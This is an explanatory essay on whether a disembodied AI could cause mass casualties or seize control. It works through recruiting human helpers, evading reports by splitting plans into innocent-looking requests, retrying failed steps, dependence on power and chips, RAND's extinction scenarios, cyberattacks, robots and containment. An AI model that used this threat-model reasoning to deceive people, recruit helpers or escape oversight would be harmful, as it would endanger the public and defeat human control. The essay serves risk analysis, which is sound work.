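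A reputation matters less when the recruits work for money. Some of Russia's recruits didn't know who their real employer was, and people who applied for errands on RentAHuman had little idea who was paying them either. The Insider reports that some saboteurs may not have known what was in the packages they carried. An AI with money could imitate this kind of hiring more easily than it could imitate IS or the PCC. But this kind of hiring relies on the least skilled recruits, who tend to do the least harm.

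Trusted go-betweens would be harder for an AI to replace. ICCT found that friends played a crucial role in recruiting young people, and that some Ukrainian refugees first heard from someone they had known before the war. Roughly 90% of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person. An AI would start with no friends or old acquaintances, but it might not need many. The organiser of the London fire found four other men himself, so an AI that won over one well-connected person could reach others through that person's friends.

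Russian intelligence officers also have a government to protect them. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals, threats remain* (2026) reports the IISS's judgement that arrests can disrupt the networks of recruits but are unlikely to deter the services directing them. Even if those services lose every recruit in a country, they can recruit more. An AI hiding from its owners would be more vulnerable, because a recruit's phone or payment records might lead investigators to the computers it was running on.

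If an intelligence service or armed group used an AI to direct its recruits, the organisation would supply the money, protection and trusted members, and the AI would handle far more conversations than the organisation's staff could. The AI wouldn't need to hide from its owners, because they would share its harmful aim.

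## What is hard to get done through other people?

Plans that are secret, long or dependent on rare skills are hard to carry out through other people, and a planner can't remove these difficulties just by being clever. Sceptics cite each difficulty as a reason to doubt that an AI without a body could be dangerous. Replies to these objections are convincing for ordinary tasks such as buying and delivering things, but much weaker for work that only a skilled person can do, because that person will often understand what the work is for.

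### Intelligence and control

In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, could study the cat's behaviour and think of ways to coax it, but if the cat didn't want to go in, his far greater intelligence wouldn't help him. Cegłowski chose Hawking because an AI would start without a body and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. He added that an AI far more intelligent than people might understand them no better than people understand cats.

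Cegłowski thought that even a body might not be enough. If Albert Einstein tried to put an unwilling cat into a carrier, he would have to use force, and the cat could resist quite well. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to get rid of emus that were damaging crops, but the emus scattered and survived. The argument is still popular, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* repeated the example of Hawking's cat in June 2026.

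*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, argues that general abilities such as planning and inventing technology help to win conflicts, and that machine minds would be easier to redesign and multiply than brains. A simpler reply is that people are much easier to direct than cats, because they respond to requests, wages and threats, which a cat doesn't understand. In real life, Hawking wouldn't have needed to outwit the cat, because he would have asked an assistant to pick it up.

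Cegłowski's doubt about whether an AI could understand people is also much less convincing now than it was in 2016. Today's systems learn from a vast amount of human writing, and they out-persuade champion debaters in typed conversations. The emus are a better example for the sceptic, though they support a narrower conclusion. The soldiers shot hundreds of birds but failed to remove the population. This is a reason to doubt that a clever attacker could wipe out a scattered species, but not to doubt that it could kill many individuals.

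Language also lets people resist in ways that a cat can't. They can ask what a job is for, or pretend to agree while they call the police.

### Keeping a plan secret

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of the people an AI approaches agree to help, 1% report it to the authorities and the rest ignore it. If the AI approaches 300 people, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The chance that at least one reports it is the same, so an AI that approaches enough people to find a helper will very likely be reported too. If only 0.1% of people report such requests, the chance that nobody reports it rises from about 5% to 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%.

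An AI could do better by approaching people one at a time and stopping as soon as somebody agrees. People who ignore it then don't affect its chance of success, which depends on whether the first person to react agrees or reports it. If people agree at rate c and report at rate r, the chance that this person agrees is c/(c + r). To recruit k helpers, the AI needs k agreements before anyone reports it, so the chance is (c/(c + r))ᵏ.

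| Invented example, with 1% agreeing | If 1% report | If 0.1% report |
|---|---|---|
| At least one helper among 300 people | 95% | 95% |
| No report among 300 people | 5% | 74% |
| One helper before the first report | 50% | 91% |
| Five helpers before the first report | 3% | 62% |

Even a careful AI would therefore probably fail to recruit five helpers if people reported it as often as they agreed to help. Innocent-looking requests would improve its chances, as they did in the earlier example with 20 roles, because few people report them. So a secret plan that needs several people is plausible mainly if the AI can split it into innocent-looking requests.

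These figures are based on the assumptions that people decide independently and that one report ends the plan. In practice, a news story about strange job offers would make all its readers more suspicious. But a report doesn't always lead to action. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, describes a case from 1993, when the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995 was trying to spread anthrax. Neighbours of one of the cult's buildings complained about a foul smell, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

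Some work is easy to split among people who don't know what it's for. Strangers will buy common goods, store them, drive them somewhere or look up public information for pay without asking why. Aum relied on this kind of ignorance. Its ordinary members helped to staff its weapons facilities, and Bleek thinks many probably didn't know what they were working on. But about a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves, rather than leaving them to people who didn't know the plan.

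Other tasks reveal their purpose to the people doing them. A mechanic can't repair a machine without knowing what it should do, and somebody asked to find out why an experiment failed needs to know what it was meant to produce. Suppliers may also check what a customer is ordering. In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire listed a report on new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA, which aim to deter bioterrorism. The company that makes the DNA knows what is in the parcel, even if the courier doesn't. Such checks aren't sufficient on their own, because AI agents have outperformed the median human expert in tests of getting past DNA screening, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field.

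Large secret projects have worked before. Most of the people who helped to build the first atomic bombs didn't know what they were making. But the American army could guard the sites, censor the workers' letters, punish anyone who talked, and truthfully tell workers that their jobs would help to win the war. An AI in hiding would have none of the army's means of keeping people quiet. It would also need somebody or something to do the work of the scientists, who knew they were designing bombs.

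### Long chains of steps

Splitting a plan into small requests hides its purpose but adds steps that can go wrong. If a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰). This is a common reason for doubting elaborate AI takeover stories.

The result changes a lot if the AI can try again. With two independent tries, a step fails only if both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time. The chance that all ten steps succeed is then 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. In general, for n steps that each allow k tries with a chance p of success, the figure is

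(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ

A plan's chance of success depends less on how many steps it has than on whether the AI can retry the ones that fail. A lost parcel or an unanswered email is easy to replace, and nobody investigates. But when a drone carrying explosives fails to go off at an airport, as happened in Leipzig, the failure itself brings the police. If each step had a 90% chance of working and each failure had a one-in-five chance of exposing the whole plan, ten steps with one retry each would succeed about 75% of the time.

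A retry also has to fix whatever went wrong. Suppose half the failures in the ten-step plan come from a fault that would also spoil the second try, such as a design that can't work. The chance of success is then about 58%, even if nobody notices anything. Some steps can't be repeated at all. If the plan needs the only engineer who has the keys to a building and she refuses, the AI can't ask another engineer instead.

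In 1990, the Aum cult released large amounts of what it believed was botulinum toxin, a powerful poison, around targets that included two American naval bases and the Japanese parliament. Bleek reports that nobody seems to have fallen ill and the authorities noticed nothing. The cult was therefore free to try again, with anthrax and then with the toxin again, and failed each time. Bleek's best guess is that it never obtained bacteria capable of doing harm, in which case repeating the attacks couldn't have helped.

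The cult eventually carried out nerve gas attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995, which killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Its leaders had shut down the weapons programmes several times because they feared police raids. These shutdowns delayed the attacks, but the police didn't follow up in time to prevent them. A persistent planner can therefore succeed after years of failure if nobody connects the failed attempts.

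### Skills that are hard to put into words

Some work fails because the person doing it lacks tacit knowledge, which is skill learned through practice and hard to put into words. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, where beginners watch someone experienced, then try the work themselves and fail many times under supervision. So an AI that can only send messages can give a helper perfect instructions and still get a useless result.

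Aum had advantages that an AI's hired strangers would lack. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and roughly two dozen properties there, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons. Bleek notes that the head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral work in virology. Yet none of the cult's biological attacks is known to have harmed anyone. One member fell into a tank that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no signs of poisoning.

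*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) bases its account of the cult's programmes on interviews and correspondence with former leaders. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the project, said at the report's launch that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria" (reported by CNAS). The cult's chief biologist had worked with viruses and lacked that feel. Danzig contrasted this with chemistry, where someone with the right training can follow a recipe.

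This is a single, strange case. Bleek attributes the failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be more competent. But he thinks the cult faced so many separate obstacles that if it had overcome one, it would have run into another. An AI adviser might have caught some of the mistakes. Researchers have since run trials to measure how much difference such advice makes in a real laboratory.

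*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these trials, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked with a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models, with the filters against dangerous biology questions turned off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

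Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on some individual tasks. For example, 69% kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. Both groups said the most helpful resource was YouTube, where they could watch somebody do the work.

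The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to join the tasks into one continuous project, so the trial left out these harder parts of a real attempt.

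*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who used ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who used only the internet. After a second attempt, the ChatGPT group had four successes. The paper gives the internet-only group's total as three in one place, but its description of who succeeded adds up to two. The groups were far too small to show whether ChatGPT helped, and experts assisted participants who got stuck.

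While preparing the pilot, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and speech, and it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. This is a small example of how an AI without a body depends on what its helpers show and tell it. Those helpers may be wrong or dishonest. Aum's leaders had the same problem, since the people running the weapons projects exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder.

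### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

The results of the large trial would be more reassuring if the novices had failed because they lacked manual skill, since better AI models wouldn't fix that. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' notebooks and AI conversations to find out why they failed. It looks at a task that required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and join them. Participants could make the choice entirely on a computer, so the AI should have been able to help.

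Rodriguez and colleagues found that fewer people chose the right materials than the original analysis had suggested. In that analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones, but only 12 succeeded, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. However, many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used the right method. The success rate was 41% among those 29, compared with 21% among the 56.

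Wrong advice therefore explains a good part of the failure. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said that the models quickly gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If all 60 people had started with the right pieces and method, and 41% had succeeded, the group would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful with their hands. Even at that rate, most of the group would have failed at one of the three tasks.

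AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that people with AI were about four times as accurate on biology problems as people with only the internet. The AI systems often did better alone than novices did with their help. The novices didn't ask the right questions, or didn't use the answers well.

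In the trials, people used AI as an adviser, so they had to ask it the right questions. A malevolent AI would direct the work itself, so it could choose the materials and tell its helper exactly what to do without waiting to be asked. For that reason, the trials may underestimate what an AI could get a novice to do. They may also overestimate it, because the participants knew what they were trying to make, whereas someone working under a cover story couldn't check a result against its real purpose.

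An organiser of the large trial, writing for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, says that the result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The organiser also warns that participants may have been slow to learn to use AI well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters consulted about the trial would still associate a fivefold benefit in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

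An AI could also recruit people who already have the skill instead of teaching novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run, so evidence is scarcest for the people an AI would have most reason to recruit.

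But hiring experts makes the plan harder to keep secret, because an expert is more likely than a novice to recognise a weapon. Willing experts exist, as Aum's chemists show, but they are rare, and an AI searching for one would have to ask many people a question that is hard to disguise.

### The time that physical work takes

An AI that found skilled, discreet helpers would still have to wait for them to do the work. On his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem without experiments "thinkism". He argues that no AI could deduce how the human body works by reading everything scientists have written about it, or produce a working fusion reactor in a day by thinking about past nuclear experiments. Somebody would still have to build and test things to learn what nobody yet knows.

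However fast an AI thinks, a project still has to wait for physical processes such as cells growing or concrete setting. If thinking takes a fraction f of a project's time and an AI reduces that part to nothing, the project becomes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. A project that is half thinking takes half as long, and even one that is 90% thinking becomes only ten times as fast.

OpenAI similarly says that AI has made its most visible progress in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check an idea without a physical experiment, while most advances in biology depend on laboratory work. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that designed 92 small proteins intended to bind to variants of the COVID-19 virus. The core planning took one or two hours and the whole design a few days, compared with weeks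 or months for a human researcher. People then had to test the proteins, and only some looked promising. The agents didn't know what equipment the laboratory had.

Robots can speed up the testing. In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments, and an automated laboratory carried them out. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the project made a protein for 40% less than the previous record. The project still took six months, about a month for each of its six rounds. Running thousands of experiments at once made each round more informative, but the next round couldn't begin until the results were in. People also chose the problem, set the limits and improved some of the ingredients, so the lower cost wasn't entirely due to GPT-5.

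A planner that chooses the wrong experiment wastes a whole round. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents usually had the necessary knowledge, since a one-sentence hint often brought it out. The test may be a little harsh, because it scored the agents against what the laboratory had decided, and a different choice could also have been sensible.

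One reply to Kelly is that an AI could replace many experiments with simulations. This works well when the relevant laws and measurements are already known, as they are for the load on an ordinary bridge, but badly when the result depends on facts nobody has measured. Simulation can shorten the list of things to test, as it did for the Stanford proteins, but it can't yet be used to determine which of them will work. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, in which an AI needs about a week, depends on new molecular machinery working almost at once.

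The other reply is that an AI doesn't age, so it could wait while scientists do the experiments and publish the results openly. But waiting is also risky. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that the developers replace the AI or somebody discovers its plan. The chance that neither happens in three years is 0.98³⁶, or about 48%. Helpers may also quit, and defenders can use the same published research.

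Kelly's objection is strongest against plans that depend on an invention. Setting fire to a warehouse, as hired saboteurs have done in Europe, requires no new science. For an AI using only existing technology, most of the delay would come from waiting for people to travel, buy things and answer their phones.

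## Would an AI still depend on people and infrastructure?

An AI needs people to keep its computers running as well as to carry out its plans. Most of the people who keep the computers running work in places like power stations, chip factories and mines, and have never had a message from the AI. If it killed them, it would soon stop working. This dependence is a good reason to doubt that today's AI systems could wipe out humanity, but a weaker reason to doubt that an AI could kill many people or rule the survivors. The dependence will also end if machines become able to do those people's jobs.

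### What keeps an AI running

The most capable AI models run on large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. The chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and without cooling they have to shut down within minutes. If the public grid fails, a data centre can switch to batteries and diesel generators, but the fuel on site usually lasts only a few days before somebody has to deliver more.

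The chips also wear out. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that they last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few companies at each step and much of the expertise in the heads of individual engineers. Power stations also need spare parts, which come from factories with their own suppliers.

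In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra debates Lee about when AI could manage without human workers. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently sustain the world's AI systems, and would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count them.

AI Impacts concludes that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself. The AI could first try to learn the jobs it depends on people to do, but it couldn't be confident of its skills until it had tested them. People would also notice an AI practising chip manufacturing more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI could instead keep the skilled workers alive and make them obey, but they live all over the world, so controlling them would be harder than winning over a small group it had chosen.

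These arguments are about sustaining something like today's AI industry, and a single system might survive on much less. Suppose an AI needs 1,000 chips at a time, each chip lasts six years, and the AI has hoarded 10,000. If chips don't deteriorate in storage, the hoard would last 60 years. The AI could perhaps outlive humanity without a chip factory, but it would still need its own power supply, robots to replace failed parts, and spares for the robots.

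The argument also assumes that the AI needs to survive. An AI with long-term goals probably would need to, because it couldn't pursue them after its computers stopped. But AI Impacts points out that some humans commit murder-suicide, and an AI that followed the instructions of a cult like Aum might have no aim beyond the killing.

### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a counterexample. They asked whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try, and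 they didn't count the collapse of society as extinction.

The first scenario was nuclear war. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

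The team took pandemics more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Vermeer and the team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them separately. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the full report, in which the team say they could neither determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

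The third scenario was malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberate damage to the climate. The team thought ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, but said it was unclear what part an AI would play. The world makes more than that weight of plastic each year, but it would still be hard to manufacture so much gas without attracting attention.

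From these scenarios, the team worked out four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

1. the aim of causing it
2. control of the key physical systems, such as chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and don't notice the plan
4. the ability to survive without human maintainers

Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction, and that it would fail unless it met all four requirements. He adds that somebody could plausibly build an AI that meets them, perhaps by accident.

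The third and fourth requirements apply at different times. At first, the AI would need people to help it, or at least not to notice what it was doing. Later, too few people would be left to run the power stations, and the AI would still have to reach the survivors. In the pandemic scenario, the team expected the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" before the AI could finish.

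The study covers only three methods, and a superintelligence might find a fourth. The team also acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine methods, so that each would have to kill fewer people. A small group of survivors would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. These points make extinction somewhat more likely than the separate scenarios suggest, but the AI would still need to be able to keep itself running. The nuclear result doesn't rule out mass casualties, since a war that used every warhead would be the worst disaster in history.

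### Ruling people instead of killing them

Critics of the study reply that an AI could gain control of people without killing most of them. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could make people work for as long as it needed them. If it still wanted them dead after that, it could use any method and take as long as it liked. On this view, RAND tested the wrong thing by calculating how many people a single disaster would kill.

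Gaining control is a different problem from killing everyone, and probably an easier one, as the critics say. But Germany already had troops in the Netherlands and had just destroyed the centre of a city. An AI without a body would first have to get control of weapons, or of people willing to use them. Workers under occupation can also refuse to cooperate. In September 1944, Dutch railway workers went on strike, and the Germans had to bring in their own railway staff to keep military trains running. An AI that depended on human engineers would have no other staff to replace them if they refused to work.

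How much this dependence protects people varies with the scale of the harm. An AI trying to cause extinction would have to keep working after its maintainers died, because it would still have to find the survivors. Its dependence on them could therefore stop it even if it didn't mind being destroyed in the end.

An AI that tried to rule without robots would need living workers who obeyed it or didn't know they were working for it. In January 2026, Cotra wrote that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. The workers could strike or sabotage equipment, so the AI's position would be less secure than if it had robots. But most power station workers do the job for their wages and their neighbours, and to cut off the AI's power, they would also have to cut off their own towns.

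An AI that causes mass casualties may need to keep running only until the attack. If it helped somebody release a disease and lost power a week later, the disease could still spread. Depending on people and infrastructure gives such an AI a reason not to attack only if it aims to survive and expects the damage to reach the power and hardware it needs. Even an attack that killed a million people in one city would leave most of the world's power stations and chip factories working.

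### Attacks on computer-controlled equipment

An AI could do without some of its human helpers by taking over computer systems that control physical equipment. Human hackers have already caused physical effects this way. In December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The companies' staff restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and switching the equipment back on by hand.

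Stuxnet, a program that researchers discovered in 2010, did more lasting damage. It destroyed about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it, and they would have needed detailed knowledge of one plant to do so. The program did little harm to other equipment. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. Neither attack is known to have killed anyone.

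These attacks show that software alone can break machines or cut off electricity, but that the outcome depends heavily on people who can repair the equipment or run it by hand. An AI could attack hundreds of electricity companies at once, but each company has its own repair crews. The harm would be much greater where companies had given up their manual controls, or where the attack destroyed large equipment that takes months to replace. An AI that brought down the grid would also soon depend on diesel for the generators that keep it running.

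The record of human attacks may understate what AI systems could do, because these systems are becoming very good at hacking. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, mentions that the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities. A better hacker could break into more systems, but to do serious damage at a plant, it would still need to know how that plant works.

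*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a much larger attack. In four sessions, participants played the US president's senior security advisers after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. The AI in the scenario controlled robots and drones as well as water and power supplies. Many participants said that the government's current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if the AI had spread so widely. They also wanted completely different responses depending on whether the attacker was China, a terrorist group or an AI, so an AI that hid its identity could gain time.

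The organisers wrote the AI's success into the scenario, so the exercise is evidence about how ready the government is, not about whether an AI could take over so many systems.

### Robots as replacements for people

An AI that controlled existing equipment would still need people to maintain that equipment, unless it had robots that could do the work. The software that runs a turbine, for example, can't fit a new blade.

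Companies are making many more humanoid robots (robots with roughly human bodies) than a year ago. Xataka's *Imaginábamos a los robots humanoides trabajando en fábricas* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Shipments in the first half of the year were almost 300% higher than a year earlier. But only 12.8% of the robots shipped in that half, or about 2,800, went to manufacturing, while 4.9% went to warehouses and logistics and a third went to entertainment. According to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), a Counterpoint analyst said that factory and warehouse humanoids were still at the proof-of-concept stage, with clearer growth likely in the first half of 2027.

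Tesla has started producing its Optimus robot but is keeping this year's machines for its own tests and data collection. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* (2026) reports that Elon Musk called reliability a central obstacle. The bank J.P. Morgan expects American companies to make 300,000–400,000 humanoids a year by 2030, according to Reuters' *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030* (2026). It lists the current bottlenecks as "hands, actuators, the brain, and production capacity". Actuators are the parts that move a robot's joints.

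Conventional industrial robots are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted more than two million at work in China alone in 2024, according to HuffPost's Greek edition. Most are mechanical arms or other automated systems built for particular jobs, so a welding arm in a car factory can't walk to a substation and repair a transformer.

RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from hostile AI control. It mainly concerns future robots that can move freely, handle objects skilfully and run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In its worst examples, a hostile state or a misaligned AI hijacks large numbers of robots, driverless vehicles and drones and uses them to attack a target such as the ports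 of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where about a million people live or work nearby.

The warning is weaker for most of today's machines. Vermeer and colleagues point out that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, so they recommend giving robots only the abilities their jobs require. They also suggest letting robots receive software updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station. This would make it harder to hijack many robots at once, though it wouldn't help if the attacker had corrupted the official update.

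Robots will probably become dangerous before they can replace people. A hijacked car only has to hit someone, whereas a maintenance robot has to find the fault, get the right part, fit it without breaking anything else, and keep doing such work for years. Widespread driverless cars and delivery drones could therefore give an AI new ways to cause mass casualties while leaving it just as dependent on electricians. Vermeer and colleagues add that if robots had already taken over much of the repair work, too few trained people might be left to restore services after an attack.

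### How long self-sufficiency might take

Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The definition includes the chips, power stations, mines and robots the AIs would need. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees, giving it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

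The two disagree mainly about robots. Cotra suspects that software limits today's humanoids more than hardware does, so better AI could quickly make them useful. Lee thinks the hardware is also a serious problem, because robot hands lack the fine touch of human hands and the machines break down too often. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week for repairs isn't worth buying, however good its software is. Lee also points to a company whose small delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier. The robots needed no major hardware breakthrough, and the company has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere.

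Lee also thinks chipmaking relies so heavily on tacit knowledge that if everyone in the industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems in these skills because it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will be better at learning by trial and error. Cotra also thinks a superintelligence might skip conventional robots and invent tiny machines modelled on living cells. This could make AI self-sufficient much sooner, but like Yudkowsky's plan with the molecules, it depends on a hypothetical technology.

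An AI might not have to trick anyone into building its robots. *The industrial explosion*, which the research group Forethought published in 2025, describes three stages in which advanced AI could transform physical production. In the first, AIs direct human workers, which could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the number of robot factories could double about once a year. The third stage is nanotechnology, machines that build things on a very small scale.

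The first stage is the most relevant to an AI without a body, because people would be doing the physical work on its instructions. Cotra and Lee imagine workers with cameras and earpieces who do exactly what an AI tells them. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with this, but the staff of Andon Market already take daily instructions from an AI for a wage. If the work were building robot factories, people would be making the machines that ended the AI's dependence on them. They would do it openly, for pay and profit, and a malevolent AI could behave well until they had finished.

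Binder uses US government tables from 2017, which record what 402 industries buy from one another, to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. In today's economy, extra factories are of little use without extra workers to staff them. If factories could make robots to do that work, the economy could put its output into more factories and robots, which could then make still more. Binder finds that such an economy could double its physical output about once a year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output.

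The start would be slower, because there are so few robots. Binder estimates that even if AGI arrived today, total output would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four years. If a stock of 40,000 robots doubled every year, it would reach 100 million in a little over 11 years. Binder expects a faster build-up because existing industries would switch to making robots, bringing annual production into the tens of millions within a few years. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

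Binder's estimate assumes that AI can already do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and that such an AI could also operate robots well. Binder says current systems are not close to meeting the first condition, and Lee would dispute the second. The yearly doubling is therefore how fast industry could grow once both conditions are met, not a forecast of when they will be.

A few jobs that machines can't do would barely slow this growth. If people still have to do a fraction h of all tasks, and everyone whose job disappears moves to those tasks, output can grow to 1/h times its original level before workers run short, or 20 times if one task in 20 is left. But an AI that planned to kill everyone would need machines to do every task. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so an economy of today's size that still needed people for 1% of its work would employ about 35 million people.

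An AI could get by with a much smaller economy, and therefore with fewer people. Lee doubts that a few thousand would be enough, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile supplied an essential material, someone would have to be there to do what the robots couldn't. Cotra thinks it matters a lot whether the number is a million or a thousand, because an AI might be able to coerce a thousand people or find that many willing helpers. An AI that needed only a thousand people could survive the deaths of nearly everyone else, as long as it kept that thousand alive and working.

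## Does isolating an AI make it safe?

Containment means limiting an AI's access to networks, machines and people so that it cannot cause harm. In its simplest form, developers try to keep the AI from affecting the world by running it on a computer in a locked room, with no internet connection and no equipment attached. The AI still affects the world if people read its answers and act on them. Developers could prevent this by letting nobody read what the AI writes, but then there would be little point in running it.

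### Why a useful AI can't be sealed off

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called confining a superhuman machine "intrinsically impractical". He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could lock up such a machine, examine its results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes, with only a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over several years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.

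At that speed, a year of thinking takes about 32 seconds of the captors' time, so a prisoner could plan every message with great care. But the prisoner would have very little new information to plan with, because a question that takes a captor a minute to type would take almost two years to arrive from the prisoner's point of view.

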